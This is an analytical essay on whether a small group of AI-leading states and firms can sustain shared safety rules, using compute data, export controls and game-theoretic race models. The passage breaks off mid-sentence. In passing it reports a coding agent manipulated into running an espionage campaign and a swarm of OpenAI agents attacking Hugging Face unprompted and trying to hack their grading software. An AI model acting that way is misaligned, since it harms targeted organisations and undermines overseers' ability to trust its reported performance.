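# Whether a Small Group of AI-Leading States and Firms Can Keep Agreeing on Safety Rules

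## Who leads frontier AI, and what rules they share

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one takes a very large number of specialised chips, which few organisations can afford. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, therefore decide what the most capable models can do and when others can use them. A few governments hold legal power over those companies or over the chips they need. These states and firms form a leading group, although it has no treaty or membership list and people can reasonably disagree about who belongs to it.

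Since 2023, members of the group have adopted several safety norms, which are shared rules of conduct for developing or releasing frontier AI. The dangers behind these norms are now real. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how hackers working for a state, which investigators identified as China, manipulated a coding agent made by the American developer Anthropic into doing most of the work of an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. There is dispute over whether the leading group can stay united on such norms, and whether unity is what makes them last.

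### The developers

The most measurable sign of membership in the leading group is compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a think tank, counts compute in equivalents of the H100, a widely used chip from the American designer Nvidia. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five leading developers, all American or American-owned, and its *AI Chip Owners* shows whose hardware they run on.

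| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Mostly its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly its parent, Meta |
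| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

The intervals overlap, so OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind may not be real. The last column matters more than the ranking for the question of rules. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and some of their suppliers are also competitors. Google supplies Anthropic, and SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

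Chinese developers have much less compute and revenue than their leading American competitors. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the compute they rent in foreign data centres at about 1.2 million H100 equivalents in November 2026, a third of all the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. Anthropic alone was using about that much a year earlier. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

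Chinese companies still belong in the leading group because of the models they build and how they release them. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's annual survey of the field, reported that Chinese companies produced 30 notable models in 2025, double the number from the year before, while American companies produced 50. Chinese language models lag American ones by an average of seven months, according to TIME. Several Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI and Alibaba, now lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once a developer has published the weights, neither it nor any government can recall them.

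The clearest recent test concerns Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July 2026. British and American government testers tried it on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break through. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the best American models completed 28.5 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17. Kimi K3 completed all 32 in one attempt out of ten, while the top closed models did so in six or seven. The testers had switched off system-level safeguards on the American models, so the comparison is with the most those models can do, and it covers only hacking. Still, a model that sometimes completes a whole intrusion is now available for download, so a safety rule that bound the five American developers but not Moonshot would leave a large gap.

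### Suppliers, and where the compute is

AI developers depend on the companies that make and house their chips. Nvidia's designs account for more than 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the chips in AI data centres. Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026), which summarises work by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, places TSMC at a chokepoint, along with ASML of the Netherlands, which makes chip-making equipment, and SK Hynix of South Korea, which makes memory. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain held by so few suppliers that they, or their governments, can cut others off. Data centres are only somewhat less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's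 AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

By the best current estimate, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz inferred these shares from customs records for a database of chip imports, which they introduced for Epoch AI on 27 October 2026.

Many writers still give a higher number. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* says the United States and China control 90% of global computing power, and Woodward and Rogoyski say much the same, apparently based on an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The figure probably comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose dataset of 500 machines put 75% of total performance in the United States and 15% in China. The newer shares add up to 82%. The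 90% figure is based on known supercomputers and the 82% figure on chip shipments, so the difference isn't evidence that compute is spreading to other countries. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) describes the American share as still growing.

American cloud companies often build abroad and Chinese developers rent abroad, so neither number measures control. The American companies probably have access to more than the 72%, and the Chinese developers have access to more than the 10%. The Chinese share is also less certain than the American one. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, and the middle of that range would be about a third of the country's compute.

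### The governments

The United States has the most authority over frontier AI, and it used that authority in 2026. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. On 16 November the department issued a rule on rented compute that requires suppliers to obtain a licence before sending chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more computing power than a small cluster of about 760 H100s.

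China's government has a firmer hold on its companies. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, has little doubt that the Communist Party sets long-term strategy and steers private effort towards it, even where the companies' interests differ. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands matter because they are home to the chokepoint companies. The European Union has few frontier developers, but American developers want to sell in its market. Woodward and Rogoyski identify only two "producer states", the United States and China, and describe everyone else as dependent to some degree. That is fair for finished models but less so for chips, since neither country can make the most advanced chips at scale without foreign suppliers.

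Even in the states that produce frontier AI, companies rather than governments hold the capability. Segal compares the roughly $3.3 billion that the US government put into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of American private investment in 2024. Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that states keep power over markets, strategic inputs and the firms themselves, while a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. He doubts that either side has much incentive to use its power towards a common end.

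Members of the group can influence one another in two ways. Relational influence means getting a particular actor to do something through bargaining, reward, threat or persuasion. The Pentagon tried this during a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, when it designated the company a supply-chain risk in what Segal calls an apparent bid to punish it. Structural influence means shaping the conditions under which others must choose, for instance by controlling an input they cannot replace. The November rule on rented compute is structural because it narrows the options of every Chinese developer, including those no American official has ever spoken with.

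### Three kinds of shared rule

Most international rules on AI are government declarations, which state an intention and carry no penalty. In May 2024, for example, ten countries and the European Union agreed at a summit in Seoul to link their AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models, in an international network. China was not among them. Such absences were common at the time. Chesterman cites a United Nations estimate from the same year that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, and that a hundred states had joined none.

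Companies usually set out their promises in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches them. Each company writes its own framework and can change it. The standard example of these voluntary promises is the set of commitments leading developers made at Seoul to publish such frameworks, and the White House Accord of September 2026 is a more recent one.

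Binding law is the least common kind of shared rule. Under the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office in Brussels can demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, run its own evaluations, and fine a company that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Act applies to American developers whether or not the US government approves, but its influence over them depends on the size of the European market. A developer that could do without European customers could avoid the Act by leaving that market.

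### Cohesion and durability

Cohesion is how far members of the group hold the same position and act on it when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Acting on the position matters most, because policy agreement, meaning closeness of positions on rules, is easy to show at a summit and is a poor guide to who will defect. To defect is to break or quietly weaken a shared rule while others keep it. Durability applies to the rule rather than the group, and is how long the rule continues to shape conduct, including after a breach, a change of government or a change in who leads the field.

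A group of states can stay united and still drop a safety rule. In February 2025 the United States and Britain both refused to sign the final statement of the Paris AI summit, and within months of each other both governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. The American institute also received a new mission that gave more weight to innovation and to protecting American companies from foreign regulation. The two governments remained close partners as their shared position changed. They also kept up the joint model testing they had agreed on in April 2024, and the two renamed institutes examined Kimi K3 in July 2026.

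A rule can also outlast the agreement that produced it, especially if it is a law. The AI Office keeps its power to fine companies even if the governments that passed the AI Act would no longer agree on it, because repeal needs a new majority. A company's own framework has no such protection. But officials can leave a law unenforced. Shortly after the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented compute, ChinaTalk questioned whether the department would apply it. American elections will also test how durable the rules are. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Understanding AI reports that AI regulation is expected to be near the top of their agenda when they take over in January.

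### Four views of what keeps rules in force

One view is that a small group can hold together because its members can watch one another and all stand to lose from a disaster that any one of them causes. Many others expect competition to break the group apart. They think the rewards for being first are so large that each developer, and each government behind it, will defect once restraint means losing the lead. A third view is that the rules don't depend on agreement, because whoever can cut off the supply of chips and models can impose terms on those who never consented. The last view is that rules made by a small group will fail without wider support, because states with no say in them have little reason to uphold them and will eventually be able to get around them with open-weight models and new suppliers.

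The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about facts that people can check. The oldest evidence comes from supplier clubs, which are small groups of producers that agree on terms for supplying a sensitive technology, such as nuclear equipment. If the first view is right, these clubs should have kept their rules for as long as they stayed united. If the third is right, the rules should have lasted only while members controlled the supply, and if the fourth is right, outsiders should have gradually weakened them. The current level of agreement on AI policy matters a great deal to people who put their hope in a united group, but rather little to those who rely on chokepoints.

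One of the other two questions is what firms do when keeping a safety promise would lose them customers or let a rival take the lead. The first two views make opposite predictions about this. The remaining question is what governments do when a safety rule conflicts with national advantage, and in particular whether the United States and China can keep to any common rule while each tries to limit what the other can build.

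## The case that a small group can hold together

People who expect the leading group to hold together point first to how few people make the decisions. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), names four of them: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. All four run companies that build AI and describe it as a huge danger. Grace thinks that if they decided together to pause, they could win over the other people they needed and work out how to enforce the pause. Those people include the leader of China, and she sees no reason to assume he can't be persuaded. Her post is mostly rhetorical questions, so it illustrates this view more than it provides evidence for it.

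Others have added reasons why a small group could keep agreeing. Its members would all suffer from the worst accidents and misuse, which gives them a common reason for caution. They deal with one another constantly, so any member that cheats can expect the others to punish it later. They could also begin with narrow rules about the gravest dangers, so they don't need to agree on everything.

### The open letter and Amodei's plan

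*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July, is a public appeal for coordination. At least 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, according to a count quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They write that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control the resulting systems. They also write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

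The signatories make a single request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request stops short of a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, and Fortune (2026) found its wording careful and slightly vague. The vagueness probably made it easier for employees of rival companies to sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the letter would help establish common knowledge, where each developer knows that its rivals also see a possible need to coordinate, and knows that the others know this too. A company that would slow down only if others did needs to know this first. But the employees gave up little by signing, and their signatures don't bind their employers.

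In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a more specific plan. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems have begun to speed up the building of their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second is that, during the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and tried to hack the software that graded their performance. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He urges every frontier company to act as if its own agents had caused the incident.

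He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders confirm that they have done so, not that training halts. He thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

The plan begins with embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would give a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access so they could check whether it follows its own safety practices, examine how it trains its models, and report incidents. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that they would have desks, badges, company laptops and mostly the same permissions as internal risk assessors. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To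 Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

In the next step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. The final step is agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. He would start with a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and mandatory tests of powerful models before release. A mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might come later. He considers a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be extremely hard to verify.

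Besides agreement, Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The Indian Express reports his argument that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law combining risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still expects companies to copy one another's good practices, because recruits and customers reward those practices. But in a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he warns against trusting self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

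### Why repeated dealings can sustain restraint

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two rivals gains by cheating whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both cheat than if both hold back. If they play only once, both cheat. Axelrod's *The emergence of cooperation among egoists* (1981) finds that whether self-interested players who meet repeatedly will cooperate without any authority over them depends on how much they care about later rounds.

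Suppose two developers follow a safety rule, and each will abandon it for good the first time the other breaks it. Write R for what each earns in a round when both keep the rule, T for what a cheater earns while the other still keeps it, and P for what each earns when neither does. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with the present one. Keeping the rule for ever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Cheating now is worth T once and P in every later round, or T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the rule is at least as good as cheating when

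d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5. The weight d reflects both patience and the chance of another round. If it reflected only that chance, a value of 0.5 would mean that the developers expected to play two rounds on average. Companies that release new models several times a year could reasonably expect more.

The risk of a shared catastrophe makes cooperation easier still. If an unrestrained race would probably end in disaster for both developers, P is far below 1, and setting it at −5 lowers the threshold to 0.2. A cheater that expected to suffer from the disaster too would also have a lower T, and once T falls to R, it gains nothing by cheating. If a developer thinks racing is nearly as good as restraint, setting P at 2 gives a threshold of 0.67. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the people in charge believe in the danger, and Amodei is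 trying to persuade them when he pleads for every company to treat the Hugging Face attack as its own.

Delay in discovering a breach has the opposite effect. If cheating is discovered only after m rounds, the cheater collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes d^m ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the original payoffs, d^m must be at least 0.5, so d must be about 0.84 for m = 4 and about 0.94 for m = 12. However long the delay, a developer keeps the rule only if it cares at least half as much about the time after discovery as about today. A company that could hide a training run for a year, and expects that year to decide who leads, would find this condition hard to meet.

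Real rivals rarely end cooperation permanently after one breach. *Pols 426 Lecture 9*, a University of Washington lecture, reports a simulation of repeated dealings in which only 17% of runs settled into lasting defection. Other runs had long periods of cooperation interrupted by sudden collapses. Such results depend on the rules the programmer gives the players, so the percentage can't be applied to AI companies. But the simulation shows that cooperation can return after a collapse, which the simple model rules out.

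Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, apply this reasoning to states. They think cooperation depends considerably on how far interests coincide, how much the future matters and how many players there are. They also stress perceptions, which are often decisive, and the institutions within which states negotiate. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, adds that states can deliberately change these conditions by altering the payoffs, extending how long they deal with each other, or reducing the number of parties that must agree. Starting with a handful of AI developers is an example of the last method.

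### How small the group has to be

The best-known argument for small groups comes from the economist Mancur Olson, whose *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) analyses collective goods. These benefit everyone in a group, whether or not they contributed. In a large group, each member's share of the benefit is usually too small to make contributing worthwhile. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, draws on Olson to explain why actors that are large relative to the whole have more reason to provide such goods and to organise others to do so.

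Frontier AI might have such a member. In *America First*, mtslive raises the possibility that the United States could pace AI progress alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. The need for a deal with China rests on the fear that China would otherwise overtake the United States. But Chinese language models are only about seven months behind on average, so a long American slowdown would use up the lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

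In the 1970s, scholars of international trade argued that a collective good like free trade needs one dominant state, as Gowa recounts in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*. Duncan Snidal disputed this in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). He used simple models to show that a dominant state's decline can leave states collectively better off, because several of them may be able to act together.

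Suppose a member that holds back loses 3 but gives every member, itself included, a benefit of 1. A member that holds back alone has a net loss of 2. If two hold back, each loses 1; if three do, they break even; and if four do, each gains 1. Four is therefore the smallest group that gains even if nobody else joins. Each of the four would still be tempted to cheat, because a member that stopped holding back would get 3 from the others' restraint instead of a net gain of 1, so the group needs the prospect of future rounds to hold it together.

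The earlier condition can be adapted to any number of members. Call the cost c, the benefit b and the number of members n. Each earns nb − c when all keep the rule, a cheater earns (n − 1)b, and everyone earns nothing once the rule has collapsed. The condition becomes

d ≥ (c − b)/((n − 1)b).

Adding members makes the right-hand side smaller, so, contrary to the usual assumption, a larger group is easier to sustain. This is because each member loses more when cooperation ends. But the formula assumes that everyone sees a breach after a single round. The table gives the lowest d at which members keep the rule when discovery takes longer, with c = 3 and b = 1.

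| Members | Breach seen after 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 21 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

Small size helps a group keep an agreement only if it lets members notice breaches sooner or settle terms more easily. Both are plausible for AI. Five developers form ten pairs of rivals and eleven form 55, and each new member adds demands to negotiate and offices to inspect.

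The example fits AI poorly in one respect, because it treats every member's restraint as equally valuable, while some dangers depend on the least careful developer. A rule against helping hackers achieves little if even one highly capable model is available without safeguards. For that rule, the smallest useful group includes every developer able to build such a model, and the Kimi K3 tests suggest that Moonshot is at least close to being one.

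### Starting with narrow rules

Narrow rules are easier to sustain because they are less of a burden to follow. If c falls from 3 to 2 in the example, a group of three gains even if no one else joins, and the threshold for a group of four drops from 0.67 to 0.33.

In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued for a small-group approach after governments failed to agree in Paris. He would separate security risks from the most advanced models from debates about innovation, inclusion and sharing the benefits, partly because the United States is more likely to join a narrow process. Britain and the United States would test models together, then bring in allies, while countries such as Singapore helped build a common understanding with China. He suggested starting with misuse by criminals and terrorists. The United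 States, China and Britain each have far more digital infrastructure to protect than any criminal group does, so all three have reason to keep powerful models from such groups, even while they compete in other areas.

National AI policies already overlap in some areas that narrow rules could cover. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, identifies four dangers that recur in these policies: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. South Korea and China both single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or more. Many governments also want developers to test models before release and to report serious incidents quickly, and the article recommends reporting them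 within about 72 hours.

This is weaker evidence of cohesion than the article's title implies. By the article's own account, loss of control is the most debated of the four dangers. Governments that adopt similar rules separately have also made no promises to one another, so South Korea could repeal its threshold without breaking an agreement with China.

Anthropic proposed a framework in June 2026 that would cover few developers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would apply only to those that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would face outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. They would have 15 days to report a serious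 security incident, five times as long as the GCSP article recommends. If the incident is also a breach of a rule, a slower report gives the developer more time to profit from it.

A rule can also be easy to check even if it hurts the companies it binds. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the investor's blog Continuations, proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each can build. It argues that recursive self-improvement depends on huge additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay it considerably. The limit would hurt both countries' companies far more than a ban on helping with bioweapons would, but large data centres are hard to hide, and neither government would have to inspect the other's models.

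### Visible breaches, long horizons and a credible response

The members must be able to see a breach soon after it happens. That is easy for a rule about releasing models, since releases are public, but very hard for a rule about the speed of research. Outlook India reports that Musk, replying to Amodei, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did so could fully comply with a release rule while still advancing quickly in private. Embedded evaluators are meant to make such internal work visible, but thezvi reported in December that the companies had not given them the full access they had promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Governments have even less means of detecting each other's breaches, since the hotline for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September lets each side report problems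 but gives it no power to look for them.

The members must also expect the future to matter. If everyone knew which generation of models would be the last important one, nobody could punish cheating on it afterward, and the reason for restraint in earlier generations would disappear too. A developer that believes automated research is about to give it a permanent lead is in nearly the same position, and models of technological races start from that case. Supporters of coordination can answer that the end point is uncertain, and that the danger becomes more obvious to everyone as such automation gets closer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to agree. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reproduces a statement in which he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until the industry has shared safety bars.

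Finally, a cheater must expect the others to respond. But a developer that abandons the rule to punish a rival also gives up its own benefits from restraint, so it has a reason to forgive. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, a developer still gains by cheating at any d below 1 if the punishment lasts only one round, and two rounds deter it only if d is at least 0.62. Punishment is also less likely in larger groups. In the example with a cost of 3, if one of eleven members cheats, the other ten still gain 7 each by carrying on without it, so their threat to end the arrangement isn't believable. If one of four cheats, the other three only break even, so they lose nothing by stopping.

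Outside penalties would solve this, but the evaluator scheme lacks them. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) sees this as the scheme's main weakness. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf argues that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The legislation Amodei outlined in November could provide such penalties for American companies. If a Chinese company broke a shared rule and Beijing did nothing, the other members would have to penalize it themselves, either by dropping the rule or by withholding something the company needs.

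## The case that competition will break the group apart

Many people doubt that members would penalize one another for breaking the rules, or would do so in time to matter. A company that takes the lead in frontier AI gains customers, and its government may gain power over other states. Rivals may not see the lead coming, and if it became permanent, the leader would have little reason to fear their threat to stop cooperating.

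*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the case for racing assumes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. To gain that advantage over a nuclear power, the state would have to undermine its rival's ability to threaten retaliation. If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state wouldn't necessarily gain such an advantage. The paper opposes racing and argues that the assumptions that motivate a race also make it extremely dangerous. But a government that made those assumptions might race anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The group can therefore break up because a member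 believes a rival is about to gain a decisive lead, even if no such lead is possible.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al.), published in March 2026 by the British policy institute Chatham House, describes binding coordination on frontier AI as close to impossible under present conditions and argues that better summits wouldn't help. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it has no incentive to constrain them through an international agreement. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Companies have commercial reasons to resist disclosure, and regulators depend largely on what developers report or choose to show them.

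The point about China applies mainly to intrusive inspection, so it doesn't rule out the proposed limit on new data centres. The hotline for AI incidents came after the paper, but it restricts neither government, so it is compatible with a deadlock.

### A race with one winner

Competition can make even cautious developers take risks they would rather avoid. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how in a simple model. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is s, the AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

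A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means capability matters more compared with cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. However, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

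s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if μ is at least en. The table applies the model's formulas to μ = 1 and gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in this model because each expects to win less often, and so has less to lose from being unsafe. Less enmity between teams lowers the risk. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions so that it can catch up. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader also takes fewer precautions if a rival is close behind. With enmity (e) at 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 takes only a fifth of the possible precautions.

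The results also depend on how much a team can gain by being careless. Doubling μ to 2 lowers the risk for two teams with an enmity of 1 from 50% to zero when they know nothing, and from 67% to 42% when they know everything. If capability matters enough and each team knows only its own, adding teams can make the race slightly safer, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to skimp on safety. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

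The assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model that most favours the pessimists is that there is only one race, so a team can't respond to a careless rival and nobody gets another chance after a disaster. Frontier AI hasn't looked like this so far, since several developers have stayed close to the front through many generations of AI systems. High enmity is also a strong assumption. A chief executive who thinks AI could kill everyone should much prefer losing to a rival over risking a disaster, which would mean low enmity. Armstrong and colleagues don't treat the race as inevitable. They suggest lowering enmity through joint projects and shared aims, and think that teams on better terms could agree to take more precautions than they would under competition alone.

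### Races in which everyone can lose

In more recent models of AI competition, developers have more to lose. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) follows three companies from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the stakes of all three.

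In the main version of Gan's model, racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the research limit that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. They race partly to win the prize and partly because each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. How much of the gap in risk between racing and the joint limit is due to the contest for the prize depends on which of these two causes Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

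The 18 months and the 75% come from judgments in a scenario by the AI Futures Project and aren't forecasts. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies put half their compute into research. Because the model assumes that companies race, it can't show that they will. It is more useful for comparing rules. One company adopting the common limit alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone, since its rivals slow down only partly. Making every company devote a quarter of its compute to safety, five times the assumed share, lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%. The White House Accord of September 2026 provides for safety controls and audits but leaves each company free to choose its speed, so in this model it doesn't slow the race.

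Shared danger can also stop a race without outside enforcement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximizing firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. The safe level of capability rises steadily, but more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed. Once the leading firm passes the safe level, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, they race. If it is high, holding back is stable and all-out racing isn't. In between, either can be stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

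In the simplest case, where the risk is constant whenever capability exceeds the safe level, two evenly matched firms at that level do at least as well by advancing in step with safety as by racing together if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Here λ is the rate of disaster, g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both race. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year in a race and safety advances at half the top speed. Holding back then lowers each firm's profit growth by 5 percentage points, which is worthwhile once the risk of disaster reaches about 5% a year. Each firm could still be tempted to pull ahead of the other, so the risk must be higher still before racing stops being stable.

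Neither firm in this model can win outright, however far ahead it gets. The model is therefore a good answer to the argument that ordinary commercial rivalry will destroy cooperation, but a weaker answer to the argument that a decisive lead will. As in the repeated game, the outcome also depends on how dangerous the firms think racing is. Two firms would race if they believed the risk was 1% a year when it was really 10%.

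Fudenberg and Koh also find that, as in the repeated game, holding back is harder to sustain if a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. Armstrong and colleagues find, by contrast, that knowledge makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model can't react to what they learn about a rival's conduct. Embedded evaluators would therefore help most if companies could respond quickly to a reported breach. If evaluators revealed only how close the competition was, they could make the race more dangerous.

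Models of this kind also simplify differences between countries. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes a race between two identical players, which it considers a reasonable picture of the United States and China, and both learn about safety at the same fixed rate. It acknowledges that private developers and smaller states may also be in the race. Because the players are identical, the model can't show whether the American advantage in compute makes restraint easier or harder.

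### How many members have a reason to stay

A group can also fall apart without a race, because a member may do better by leaving and still benefiting from the others' restraint. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties, which no third party can enforce, and concluded that they can do little when many countries share a resource. In a standard version of the argument, each additional unit of restraint brings the same benefit, while the total cost rises with the square of the amount of restraint. Under those conditions, no more than three countries have a reason to stay in the treaty.

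The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose one unit of restraint gives every developer a benefit of 1, whether or not it belongs to the group, and a developer that holds back by q units loses q²/2. A developer acting alone holds back by 1 unit, because it would lose more than it gained from any further restraint. A group of k members chooses what is best for all of them together. Each unit of restraint gives the group a total benefit of k, so each member holds back by k units.

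In a group of four, each member holds back by 4, at a cost of 8. A member that leaves holds back by only 1, at a cost of 0.5, and saves 7.5. It loses 3 in benefits from its own restraint. The other three now form a smaller group and each hold back by 3 instead of 4, which costs it another 3. Leaving therefore makes it better off by 1.5. In a group of three, the saving and the loss are both 4, so a member is indifferent. In general, a member of a group of k gains

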